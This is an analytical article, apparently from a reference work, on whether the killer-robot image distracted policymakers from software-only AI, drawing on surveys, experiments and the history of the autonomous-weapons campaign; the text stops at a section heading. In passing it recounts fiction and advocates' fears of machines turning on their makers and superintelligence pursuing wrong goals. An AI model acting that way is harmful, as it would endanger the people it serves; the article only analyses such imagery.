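# Killer robots and software-only AI: how the robot image shaped policy attention

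## The robot as the usual picture of dangerous AI, and the charge against it

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do things people associate with intelligence, such as recognising a face, translating a letter or planning a route. Films, novels and newspapers have long pictured dangerous AI as a robot, often with a human body, that turns on its makers or hunts people down. But most AI is software that runs on servers and phones, and it affects people through what it writes, recommends or decides. Critics say the robot picture leads people to overlook this software. They argue that if voters, journalists and officials expect the danger to come from robots, officials will write rules for robots and armed drones and leave the software for later.

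The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* makes the charge most plainly. The institute, a think tank that has worked since 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks, complains about news stories that illustrate warnings about AI with an evil-looking robot carrying a weapon. It worries about superhuman intelligence with the wrong goals, which "needs no robotic body, merely an internet connection" to cause trouble. But it also lists whether to develop lethal autonomous weapons among the questions worth arguing about.

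Critics with quite different worries make the same complaint about the robot image. *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI*, from Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), argues that US defence officials who explain AI-enabled war through the Terminator may hide "mundane" uses of AI in data processing, analysis and decision support. In *The New York Times*, the writer Ed Finn called killer-robot tales a dangerous way to think about AI because stories influence decisions about how such systems should work. Good Authority, a political science site, asked whether Finn's claim was true and reported that new research gave a more complicated answer. These critics also disagree about which software the public overlooks. Some mean a future superintelligence and others mean a military database or a hiring program already in use, so a policy that addresses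 one critic's concern might not address another's.

### Bodies, software and attention

An embodied system, such as a robot vacuum cleaner, a drone or a vehicle, is a machine that acts on the world through its own physical parts. A software-only system, such as an email spam filter, has no body of its own and acts through text, code, networks or the people who follow its output. According to *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a robot typically takes in its surroundings through sensors and exerts force through actuators, such as a gripper or a turning wheel, while AI can be entirely software. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (2018) makes a similar distinction, listing voice assistants, search engines and face recognition as "purely software-based" AI, and advanced robots, self-driving cars and drones as AI in hardware.

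Robots and AI overlap only partly. Many factory arms have little autonomy or capacity to reason, as *Embodied AI* (2025) points out, and many chatbots and virtual assistants have no body. A software agent is a software-only system that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision. It can still do a good deal in the physical world by sending commands to machinery or instructions to people, but it counts as software-only because the machinery is not part of it.

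In war, AI can be dangerous with or without a robot body. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It is known as a killer robot among campaigners and as a lethal autonomous weapons system in UN documents. A decision-support system is software that recommends an action, such as attacking a particular target, which a person then approves or rejects. People can die as a result of its recommendations, but it is much harder to illustrate than a robot.

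Framing means presenting an issue through some of its features, which guides what people think the problem is and how they would solve it. The fullest study of the robot picture, the Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), uses climate change as an example. People who frame it as a technological problem turn to remedies such as geoengineering, while people who frame it as an environmental problem turn to politics and human behaviour. Embodiment framing presents dangerous AI as a physical machine, usually a robot. This framing has persisted since chatbots arrived. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) still counts the humanlike machine of science fiction among the most common frames of AI. But participants in that study also called current systems "assistants", "proto-entities" and an "invisible friend", which suggests that many people who have met AI as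 text no longer have one settled picture of it.

Agenda-setting is the process that brings some problems, and not others, to policymakers' attention. Crowding out happens when one problem takes attention away from another. The charge against the robot image is mostly that it crowded out software-only AI. This is hard to establish because two subjects can gain attention together, and we cannot tell from low interest in software how much there would have been without the robot image.

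*The Algorithmic Blind Spot* (Karthikeyan and Boudourides, 2026) makes a related charge, arguing that debate over whether robots should have rights pushes the harm from biased algorithms to the margins. It counts 9,694 publications on robot rights and the moral status of machines, and 8,769 on reducing bias. Yet 902 policy documents were linked to the bias research and only 136 to the robot research, and the bias research had about three times as many grants per publication. The paper interprets the gap as a mismatch between what scholars discuss and what institutions take up, and expressly declines to claim that one subject displaces the other. If robots had displaced algorithms in policymakers' attention, more policy documents ought to be linked to the robot research than to the bias research. The counts cover research on robot rights rather than fear of robots, so they bear on killer robots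 only by analogy.

### Why stories give intelligent machines a body

In a 2018 study, the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge offered three explanations for why fictional machines look human. First, people, at least in the West, regard humans as the most intelligent animals, so they model other intelligent beings on themselves, as they have done with gods, angels and demons. Second, storytellers tend to give machines the work of people, so the machines look like metal versions of the workers they replace. The golden attendants that the god Hephaestus makes in Homer's *Iliad* stand in for servants, and C-3PO in *Star Wars* stands in for a translator and diplomat. Third, film and television need bodies on the screen. Viewers sympathise easily with the robots of the series *Westworld* because human actors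 play them. None of these explanations depends on where the danger of real AI lies, which is a fair reason to distrust the humanlike robot as a guide to that danger.

Stories have long portrayed artificial beings as dangerous. Talos, a bronze automaton of Greek legend, patrolled the shores of Crete and threw stones at pirates and invaders. The creature in Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) is flesh, but the novel supplied the plot in which a creation rises against its maker. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", applied that plot to artificial workers who destroy their masters. *The Terminator* (1984) draws on both works, as TechSpot's *The Terminator at 40* recounts, and retells the machine uprising through the fears of 1980s America. The film cost $6.4 million to make and earned more than twelve times that at the box office.

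*The Terminator* is only partly a robot story. Its humanoid killer works for Skynet, a military computer network with no body, which starts a nuclear war. A year earlier, in *WarGames*, a teenager nearly set off a world war by hacking into a military supercomputer. Stories about bodiless or nearly bodiless machines are much older. Medieval rumour credited the scholar Roger Bacon with a bronze head that could answer any question. In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live underground and depend on one vast machine, which they worship until it fails. Isaac Asimov closed his collection *I, Robot* with "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), in which great computers manage the economies of the world's four regions and begin to make errors that look deliberate. The AI in Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966) is housed in a mainframe, and in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels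 benevolent, distributed Minds do the governing.

Readers and filmgoers therefore already had images of powerful software, some from the same films as the robots. The robot images spread further, partly for commercial reasons. Studios back films that resemble earlier successes, and newspapers short of time and money pick from a small stock of familiar, sensational images. The Royal Society observed that many British news outlets choose the Terminator when they write about AI safety. The embodied picture also reached Parliament in October 2022, when a humanoid robot artist, Ai-Da, presented to the House of Lords. XR Stories' *Expert views about missing AI narratives* cites some of the press coverage as typical of how society depicts AI, as embodied and gendered.

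Intelligent machines in Japanese fiction usually have bodies too, but they appear more often as friends or tools than as slaves or servants. Mighty Atom, known in English as Astro Boy, was the friendly hero of a manga that ran from 1952 to 1968. Tetsujin-28, from 1956, is a remote-controlled machine with no autonomy. Japan's standard image of an intelligent machine, its equivalent of the Terminator, is Doraemon, a podgy blue robot cat. A body therefore does not make a machine frightening. If the image of the menacing robot shaped policy in Britain or the United States, Japanese policy should differ in ways that industry and politics cannot explain. The Royal Society and the Leverhulme Centre limited their first phase of work to the English-speaking West and left such comparisons for later.

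### What robots could overshadow

The Royal Society argued that the robot picture first harms public debate. Too much emphasis on implausible AI and humanoid robots "could overshadow issues that are already creating challenges today", which are harder to turn into a gripping story. Its examples were the robustness of digital infrastructure, the effect of machine learning on bias and accuracy in decisions, and the privacy and agency of individuals and groups. It thought discussion of work suffers similarly when people talk only about robots replacing humans directly and neglect new forms of business. The Royal Society's earlier piece from the same project, *The stories we all tell about technology AI narratives* (2017), compared the humanlike AI of popular stories with real systems that help doctors detect breast cancer or help emergency services respond to floods.

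Policymakers could absorb the picture themselves, or respond to it because the public has absorbed it. The Society expected several kinds of bad regulation to follow. Inflated hopes might persuade governments to let an industry grow without intervention. False fears might lead them to stifle innovation with rules, or to spend time and money regulating something that needs no regulation. This last risk is closest to the charge that the robot image delayed rules for software, but the charge holds only if officials would otherwise have spent the time on software.

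These warnings rest on expert opinion. More than 150 academics, journalists, policymakers, business people and others took part in four workshops in Cambridge and London between May 2017 and May 2018. The organisers wrote up the discussions but did not attempt a systematic review or measure any effect on policy. They said research was still needed to trace how media coverage affects public perception and policy. Their wording is suitably careful, with "could" and "may" throughout. The press release, the Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), was a little bolder, changing the study's "potentially significant consequences" for research, funding and regulation to "significant consequences".

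The workshops also produced an argument in favour of the robot image. Images of the mushroom cloud dominated early thinking about nuclear technology, and some participants believed that the resulting fear had been useful because it pushed researchers and operators to build safety into their working cultures. Genetically modified crops suggested the opposite. People associated them with corporate control and globalisation, and the organisers concluded that such worries can draw debate away from a technology's actual risks and benefits. Both accounts draw on the experience of people who had been close to those disputes, so they show only that a vivid fear might either encourage safety or distract from the actual risks and benefits.

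*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) offers a more general theory of how shared pictures of the future influence governments. It starts from what Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology, calls sociotechnical imaginaries: visions of a desirable future that people share, that institutions stabilise, and that depend on advances in science and technology. When a group treats one future as settled, only a few responses look sensible, and governments consider fewer policies. The paper illustrates this with three manifestos. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects misaligned superintelligence to wipe out humanity, calls for a global "off switch". The investor Marc Andreessen, who believes that more technology can solve any material problem, treats regulation as an obstacle. The Distributed AI Research Institute puts present harm to marginalised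 groups first and expects AI to entrench inequality unless communities gain power over research.

The theory would explain how the robot image could narrow a government's view, but none of the three manifestos used as evidence is about robots. Oldenburg and Papyshev also concede that they did not study how such ideas reach policymakers, and do not know whether it happens through lobbying, the media or some other channel. A manifesto can show how a vision limits its own author's proposals, but not that a minister dropped an option because of that vision. Oldenburg and Papyshev do read Andreessen's manifesto as associating critics of technology with outdated tropes such as Frankenstein and the Terminator. The robot image could in this way slow the governance of software without taking attention from it, by making every warning about AI sound like the plot of a film.

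### Four routes from picture to policy

Film robots could plausibly affect law through public opinion, legal definitions, the choice of forum, and the transfer of ideas and people. Each route could hinder or help the governance of software.

Most critics think the robot image affects policy through public opinion. *Scary Robots*, a 2019 survey of the British public by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, found that a quarter of those who described AI equated it with robots. If people like them ask for protection from robots, policymakers may pay less attention to software. But the robot image may also make people uneasy about AI of every kind, in which case software would get more attention too.

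A legal definition of AI built around machines that move will miss programs that don't. In *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, Krafft, Young and colleagues (2019) examined 40 policy documents from 2017 to 2019. Fifteen made recommendations about AI without defining it. Among the definitions in the others, 57% compared AI with human thought or behaviour, whereas most AI researchers they surveyed preferred definitions based on ideal reasoning or behaviour, such as accomplishing a specified goal. Krafft and colleagues feared that policymakers who pictured a humanlike machine would overlook systems already in use. They cited municipal employees who did not regard automated licence-plate readers as AI, although 80% of the surveyed researchers did.

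However, a definition that likens AI to humans does not reliably imply a body. One such definition in the sample, from a House of Commons committee, describes AI as a set of statistical tools and algorithms that form "intelligent software". The researchers had the most trouble classifying the one robot on their list, the Roomba vacuum cleaner. Only 60% classed it as AI, compared with 93% for the voice assistant Siri. The study therefore shows that policymakers and researchers describe AI differently, but leaves open whether robots caused the difference.

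The forum determines who takes part in a discussion and what they may discuss. States discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty, and since 2017 have done so in a Group of Governmental Experts that decides by consensus. Diplomats in an arms-control body work with the concepts of weapons law, and software that is not a weapon may fall outside their mandate. That would delay governance of such software only if no other body took it up, or if the Geneva talks absorbed people and money that another body needed. The talks could equally give governments their first practice in negotiating about AI.

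Ideas and people can also move from one field to another. Someone who has worked for years on killer robots acquires contacts, arguments and a vocabulary, and may later apply them to other AI. Meaningful human control, the demand that a person understand, direct and answer for a machine's use of force, could be applied more widely, since a regulator might ask for something similar when a program refuses a loan. This route is more likely than the others to help, but a rule that suits a single attack by a single weapon may fit badly with software that makes thousands of small decisions an hour.

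### What delay and help would mean

Anyone who claims that the robot picture delayed the governance of software is comparing the actual world with one in which people never pictured dangerous AI as a robot. If the picture caused delay, governments in that other world would have adopted rules for software-only systems sooner, or would have had stronger ones by the same date. If it helped, their rules would have come later or been weaker. The rules might also have been much the same in both worlds.

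The robot image can be useful even if it is inaccurate. *Weaponized AI Narratives* (2026) treats science fiction as speculative modelling that highlights the relation between military automation and the erosion of human control. An official who learned from such stories to ask who is in control could usefully ask the same question about a welfare algorithm, even though it has no body.

The robot image's effect on policy attention needs to be assessed separately from its effect on rules. If a parliament holds ten debates on robots and none on software, that focus hasn't prevented a software law unless the parliament would otherwise have passed one. The effect on rules may also differ by type of software. For example, the robot image might delay rules for targeting programs but have no effect on those for credit scoring.

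Nobody can observe how policy would have developed without the robot image, so the case has to rest on indirect evidence: dates, the wording of definitions and mandates, records of what officials considered and set aside, and areas of policy where the robot never came up. Other causes can produce the same evidence. For example, the European Commission reported in 2018 that EU research programmes had funded AI since 2004 "with a specific focus on robotics", with up to €700 million for 2014 to 2020. Europe also made more than a quarter of the world's industrial and professional service robots, and the Commission wanted to support an industry in which Europe already led. The projects it listed included a weeding machine, a robotic prosthesis and robots for car plants, which have little to do with the image of the killer robot.

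Timing can also mislead. Engineers built armed drones before they built capable chatbots, so governments could have discussed the drones first even if no film had influenced them. If rules for software came years after discussion of killer robots, the gap counts as a delay only for software that was already in use or that officials had good reason to expect.

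## Whether the robot image changes opinion or displaces other worries

The robot image can affect policy through public opinion only if it changes what people think about AI. The claim that it delayed attention to software-only AI also depends on whether worry about robots makes people less worried about software. Researchers have studied both effects with opinion polls and with survey experiments, which give randomly assigned groups different wording or material and compare their answers. Most research on the first effect concerns autonomous weapons.

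### How many people picture a robot

The finding in *Scary Robots* that a quarter of people equated AI with robots comes from a single open question. Before ChatGPT was released, the research agency GfK surveyed 1,078 members of an online panel for the BBC and weighted the results to match the UK population. Some 85% had heard of AI, and 622 people explained how they would describe it to a friend. Of those, 156 (25%) mentioned robots, while 42% described computers doing something like thinking, learning or making decisions. Some who used the word "robot" may have meant little more than a clever machine.

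Cave, Coughlan and Dihal feared that people who imagine AI with a body might worry about gun-toting killer robots and neglect algorithmic bias. They did not test this, and none of the eight visions of the future in their survey concerned bias. The responses don't suggest that the public was preoccupied with armed machines. While 51% were concerned that people would rely too much on machines, which would replace humans in jobs and relationships, and 45% that computers might become more powerful than us, only 34% were concerned about smarter weapons. However, the survey presented these weapons as a gain in military strength, which may have made them sound more welcome. Just 14 people mentioned fiction when they described AI, and two of them named *The Terminator*.

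Films may do more to shape what people can picture than what they expect to happen. In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest who were not studying science or technology, half of them before generative AI became widespread and half after. They asked each student to imagine a very bad future with AI and robots and a very good one, however unlikely, and asked separately what the student expected. For many, the first image of the bad future came from *The Terminator*. About a third used films as shorthand, and one answered "Like the Matrix!" The students described good futures more briefly and abstractly.

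But the students did not usually treat the films as forecasts, though they thought milder versions of the same problems might come true. A small group of students cannot show how common this is in the population, but it suggests how the robot could come up constantly in conversation and still have little effect on how people answer polls.

### Opposition to killer robots, with and without the name

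In 2013 Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, asked 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons through the polling firm YouGov. openDemocracy's *How scared are people of “killer robots” and why does it matter?* reports that about 55% opposed the weapons, 26% favoured them and 18% were unsure. Nearly 40% of the whole sample were strongly opposed, and 10% were strongly in favour. On a second question, 53% supported a campaign to ban the weapons.

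Later polling found similar opposition elsewhere. In December 2018 Ipsos polled people in 26 countries and found 61% opposed and 22% in favour, according to Human Rights Watch (2019). The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which Human Rights Watch coordinated, commissioned the poll. Campaigners have a legal reason to care about such figures because the Martens clause, a provision in the laws of war, appeals to the "dictates of the public conscience" where existing rules fall short.

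Critics of the campaign suspected that its name and the associated film imagery had frightened people into these answers. Carpenter tested this in the 2013 poll. Half the sample read a question in dry military language about "weapons", while the other half read about "lethal robots". The question about the ban campaign referred to "autonomous weapons" for one half and "killer robots" for the other. The wording made almost no difference to the answers, and the variation was within the poll's margin of error. Carpenter concluded that campaigners were channelling a fear that people already had.

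Kevin Young and Carpenter tested the question further in a 2018 article for *International Studies Quarterly*, which they summarised for Good Authority. They too surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, and asked which films and series people had seen from a list of popular titles, including several with killer robots. Half the sample answered this before the questions about autonomous weapons, so that the titles served as a prompt, and the other half answered it afterwards. Neither the prompt nor the label "killer robots" had a significant effect on opinion overall. In the summary, they describe the label result as agreeing with an earlier exploratory analysis, but that analysis may have used the same respondents, so the two findings on the label should perhaps count as one.

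People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and more opposed still if they had answered the film questions first. The link between viewing and opposition is hard to interpret because fans may differ from other people in ways that also affect their view of weapons. The effect of question order on fans is better evidence because people were randomly assigned to an order. But it appeared only among the most devoted viewers, and results from such a small part of the sample are unreliable.

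Young and Carpenter inferred, partly from the reasons people gave, that most Americans fear the weapons themselves. In Carpenter's first analysis of the 2013 comments, the most common objection was that a machine cannot match human judgement of a situation. Others mentioned accountability, empathy and machine error. Hardly anyone referred to science fiction, although one undecided person wrote of "the terminator in real life". These reasons are some evidence, but people don't always know where their beliefs come from. Someone who learned from films to distrust a machine's judgement might give the same answer as someone who learned it from a faulty satnav.

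### What the missing effect can rule out

An experiment that finds no significant effect may have been too small to detect one. Suppose 55% of people oppose autonomous weapons under the neutral name, and researchers compare two groups of 500. The standard error measures how far the gap between the groups typically strays from the true gap by chance. Here it is the square root of 2 × 0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 500, or about 3.1 percentage points. By the usual convention, a gap is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, or about 6.2 points.

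If the name "killer robots" raised opposition by 6 points, an experiment of this size would detect the effect only about half the time. It would miss a true effect of 5 points nearly two times in three. Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect, which these groups provide only when the true effect is close to 9 points. The same chance of detecting a 3-point effect would require more than 4,000 people in each group. Weighting a sample to match the population usually reduces precision a little further.

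Given these results, the name is unlikely to account for most of the opposition. It could still shift opinion by a few points, which could matter in a close vote but is much less than the campaign's critics had in mind.

The timing of the experiment also limits what it can show. By 2013, most people in both the "killer robots" and neutral-wording groups had lived with robot films for decades, so one more mention may have added little to the impression they already had. Films may also affect people's opinions in different ways. Carpenter (2013), in *Beyond Robopocalypticism*, pointed out that killer-robot fiction is not always apocalyptic and that American film and television treat armed machines in very different ways. A list of titles might remind one person of a murderous robot and another of a loyal one, so the average opinion would hardly change.

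The charge of delay has a more basic problem, because both groups read about an armed machine and neither read about software without a body. The experiments tested whether a frightening name makes such a weapon more frightening, not whether the weapon draws concern away from a database that recommends targets or a program that screens job applicants.

### Opposition that depends on the circumstances

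Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, built on Carpenter's poll by testing how firm the opposition was. His 2016 article compared people who received no context with people who read, for example, that the weapons would protect American troops or would work better than the alternatives. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary. Horowitz calls the opposition "contextual" in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*. He argues that most people know little about the subject, so how governments and campaigners present it can shape what they think.

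Carpenter replied that Horowitz had tested only considerations in the weapons' favour, and that opposition might have risen if he had told people about civilian deaths or robots going haywire. Carpenter also thought that leading scenarios were the wrong way to measure public conscience, and noted that without any context, 48% of Horowitz's respondents opposed the weapons and 38% supported them. Horowitz answered that he had never claimed to measure conscience, and that he had told some people the weapons were no more effective than other weapons. He had left out scenarios in which they performed worse because Carpenter had already shown that people were opposed to the weapons, and he expected such scenarios to increase the opposition. Both found more opponents than supporters, and both accept that context changes opinion. Horowitz used a convenience sample, so his percentages are a weaker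 guide to the whole population than Carpenter's.

*Algorithmic Aversion?*, an experiment with 999 Americans in June 2022, measured how information about accuracy affects preferences between autonomous and remote-controlled drones. Participants read about a UN-backed operation against insurgents in Nigeria in which the commander must choose between a remote-controlled drone, whose human pilot selects the targets, and an autonomous one, whose targets are selected by a computer program. Only 7% of those who read nothing about accuracy preferred the autonomous drone. The odds of preferring it were about twice as high among people who read that the two drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents. Among people who read that the remote-controlled drone made somewhat more mistakes, the odds were about ten times those of the equal-accuracy group, which corresponds to roughly six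 people in ten preferring the autonomous drone. A still larger advantage in accuracy added little.

Both options in this experiment are flying machines armed with missiles, so having a body cannot explain why people rejected one of them. The options differed in who or what chose the target and in how many mistakes people expected. In a separate sample of 300 Americans, people estimated, on average, about a 55% risk of hitting the wrong target for the autonomous drone and 37% for the other. *Algorithmic Aversion?* suggests that apocalyptic robots in popular culture may add to this distrust, but it did not test the idea. If films are responsible, information about accuracy can overcome much of their effect.

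The researchers also told one group that military officers would be held responsible for any unlawful killing of civilians. This did not increase support for the autonomous drone, but the researchers warned against concluding that people don't care about responsibility. In another of their surveys, 57% of respondents thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for civilian deaths if the drone was autonomous.

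Accuracy also matters to people outside the United States. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes an experiment in which information about the risk of hitting the wrong target had similar effects in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. It made no significant difference whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state.

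### Whether the objection spreads to military software

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) examined whether people who strongly object to killer robots also distrust other military AI. Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people online between January and March 2026, 1,000 in each of nine countries. They rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). The table gives the average ratings in four of the countries. Comparisons between uses within one country are more reliable than comparisons between countries, where people may use the scale differently.

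| Military use of AI | UK | Germany | US | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyses satellite images to find supply routes | 5.08 | 5.33 | 5.22 | 5.40 |
| Recommends safe evacuation routes | 4.94 | 5.10 | 5.15 | 5.33 |
| Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications | 4.71 | 4.91 | 4.99 | 5.36 |
| Identifies possible targets for air strikes | 4.67 | 4.92 | 4.85 | 5.38 |
| Suggests attack options during combat | 4.45 | 4.80 | 4.83 | 5.28 |
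| Detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention | 3.89 | 4.15 | 4.31 | 5.06 |

Fully autonomous lethal force had the lowest rating in all nine countries, but its rating fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in the UK. The question described a defence system, and the ratings might have been lower if it had described an attacking weapon.

The survey also found strong objection in principle to machines that decide whom to kill. In Britain, average agreement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control was 6.13 out of 7. Yet people who objected more strongly were hardly less favourable to the six uses overall. Jungherr and colleagues compared possible explanations on a common scale, where a positive coefficient means more support for military AI. Belief in the general benefits of AI had a coefficient of 0.63, while objection to lethal autonomy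 had one of −0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. Willingness to use military force was the second-strongest predictor of support.

When Jungherr and colleagues analysed support for fully autonomous lethal force alone, the objection was associated with lower support (coefficient −0.17), but belief in AI's benefits had a stronger, positive association (0.74). The survey was conducted only once, so it cannot show that either attitude causes support.

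Surprisingly, people who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more favourable to its military use. Some may think their own country must not leave a dangerous technology to its enemies. Others may simply see AI as important, for both good and ill. The survey data don't distinguish between these explanations, but either would make it hard to predict how a frightening image of AI affects support for regulation.

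These results count against the idea that the killer robot affects everything people think about AI. They are also not very encouraging for anyone who hopes that concern about killer robots will help to govern software. The objection to machines that kill on their own did not extend far to a program that identifies targets for air strikes, which people in all four countries in the table rated more favourably. They may have had good reason, since a person can still reject the program's suggestion. The questions also did not separate systems with bodies from systems without them, because the six uses varied in how lethal they were and how much they left to the machine. Jungherr and colleagues think that political actors would themselves have to connect autonomous killing with other military uses.

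### Whether worry about one danger reduces worry about another

Experts interviewed by XR Stories suspected that popular stories distract the public from what AI can do now, and that talk of superintelligence may distract from today's pressing issues. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions complaints of this kind, such as critics' claim that talk of human extinction increases hype and investment, which then distract from present harms. Even if investment has risen, the talk may not have caused the rise, and more investment need not mean less effort on present harms. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the money and the rapid development then made people worry about extinction.

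Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint on the public in three experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI threatening humanity's existence. Another read about current harms, such as bias or misinformation, and a third read about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

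Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The extinction headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in the first and third experiments. If that fear had crowded out other concerns, ratings of present harms should have fallen. The table gives the change in those ratings among people who read the extinction headlines, with p-values corrected for the large number of hypotheses. Values below 0.05 are usually considered statistically significant.

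| Rating of present harms | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 (p below 0.01) | – | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| Likelihood (1–10) | – | +0.36 (p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
| Impact (1–10) | – | −0.42 (p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

Five of the six changes are increases, although only one is statistically significant. The one decrease, a fall of 0.42 in the perceived impact of present harms, is what the critics would predict, and it narrowly missed statistical significance. The third experiment did not reproduce it. Based on Hoes and Gilardi's figures, the true effect in that experiment likely lies between a fall of about 0.2 and a rise of about 0.4. This result is much more informative than the null result on the name "killer robots", because the range excludes a fall as large as the one in the second experiment.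 The second experiment, however, included Britons and had each person rate one statement about present harms, while everyone in the third was American and rated all the statements.

Participants also thought present harms more likely than existential ones, and AI more capable of causing them, whichever headlines they had read. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes concluded that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of attention to present problems. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, went further and called the claim of distraction untrue. The experiments better support Hoes's conclusion, because they measured what people thought after reading five headlines once, and years of similar coverage might have a different effect.

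Hoes and Gilardi did not test robot imagery. They varied which danger their headlines described, but the criticism of the robot image is about how people picture a danger. A direct test would give everyone the same warning about AI, illustrated with an armed robot for some and a rack of servers for others, and then ask about bias, surveillance and other harms from software. Their result still makes it less plausible that robots greatly distract people from other harms, because extinction is at least as dramatic a subject.

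Hoes and Gilardi also did not test the attention of legislators. A survey respondent can rate both extinction and bias as serious concerns, but a parliamentary committee that spends a hearing on killer robots cannot spend the same hearing on credit scoring. Because money and expert staff are limited too, governments could neglect software even while public concern about it held steady. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's finding weighs against distraction in individuals, but regards the effect on institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention as unsettled. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

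## How campaigners made autonomous weapons a disarmament issue

In 2007 only a few specialists were debating autonomous weapons, but by the end of 2013 governments had agreed to discuss them in Geneva. Charities and human rights groups did much to bring this about, and their decisions are the best evidence of how the robot image affected organisations that choose which dangers to work on.

For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), Carpenter interviewed leading campaigners in depth and took part in key campaign events as an observer. The study covers one campaign and relies heavily on insiders' memories. Campaigners who later succeeded may remember their early doubts as better reasoned than they were, and nobody can compare their campaign with a similar one that people did not associate with film robots. But Carpenter had followed the subject since 2007 and in 2011,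 before the campaign existed, wrote about the lack of one. The long inaction of most disarmament groups is therefore well documented, though their reasons are less certain.

### Warnings that sounded like science fiction

Noel Sharkey, a professor of AI and robotics at the University of Sheffield, was already known in Britain as a judge on the television series *Robot Wars* when he wrote in *The Guardian* in August 2007 about the first armed battlefield robots in Iraq. In an excerpt in Kurzweil Library's *Robot wars are a reality* (2007), he called for international legislation and described the machines as "not bright enough to be called stupid". He later proposed a global ban on autonomous weapons until they could obey the rules that protect noncombatants. Scientific American explained that computers still could not pick a cow out of a barnyard scene, so they had little hope of telling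 friend from foe in the smoke of battle.

Some of the press found Sharkey's warnings funny. When he warned in 2008 that terrorists might use robots, The Register's *AI prof* (2008) carried the headline "The robot terrorists are coming! Aiee!" Sharkey was partly responsible for the tone, since he had published an article called "March of the killer robots" and told journalists he was courting their attention. But he also thought science fiction had misled the armed forces. He complained in Times Higher Education's *Danger, danger* (2009) that the military had a strange view of AI, and in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* he partly blamed a "mythical narrative" for misunderstandings about what robots could do. If he was right, the robot image made the warning sound silly and also led officers to trust the machines too much.

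In September 2009, Sharkey, the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosophers Peter Asaro and Rob Sparrow founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC). They wanted governments to discuss banning armed autonomous machines. ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009) also proposed limits on the range and weapons of remote-controlled machines, and bans on nuclear-armed unmanned systems and robot space weapons. In 2010, 21 participants in a Berlin workshop signed a longer statement, which declared it unacceptable for machines to decide to use force, whether to start a war or to kill a person.

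Disarmament charities turned down ICRAC's request for help. Carpenter reports in Good Authority's *The SkyNet factor* (2014) that they feared people would see the subject as science fiction or accuse them of whipping up Hollywood-style fears. In the earliest charity statement on autonomous weapons, the charity conceded that "some may dismiss" such robots as science fiction but insisted that they were coming closer. Carpenter counts six years between the first warnings from scientists and the launch of a campaign, and on this account the robot image at first delayed action even on robots.

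Not every charity held back. The British group Landmine Action supported a treaty against machines that choose their own targets as early as 2008, according to Stop Killer Robots' *The story so far*. ICRAC's founders also give a different account in *Armed military robots* (Altmann, Asaro and colleagues, 2013), which does not mention a refusal. They recall that Richard Moyes, who had worked on the bans on landmines and cluster munitions, approached them early on and discussed the subject with other organisations. The two accounts may describe different years or charities, but together they suggest that the embarrassment was common but not universal.

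The influence of leading advocacy organisations may also explain the delay. *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda* (Carpenter, 2011) argued that a few well-connected organisations largely decide which weapons attract campaigns. Small groups can raise an issue, but others rarely join until an organisation such as Human Rights Watch or the International Committee of the Red Cross adopts it. Fear of ridicule could therefore have held back many groups by deterring just one leading organisation. But a leading organisation could have had other reasons to wait. Landmines had injured people for decades, whereas fully autonomous weapons had no known victims whom campaigners could introduce to ministers. With only one campaign to examine, nobody can say how much of the six-year delay was due to the robot image.

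### What changed in 2012

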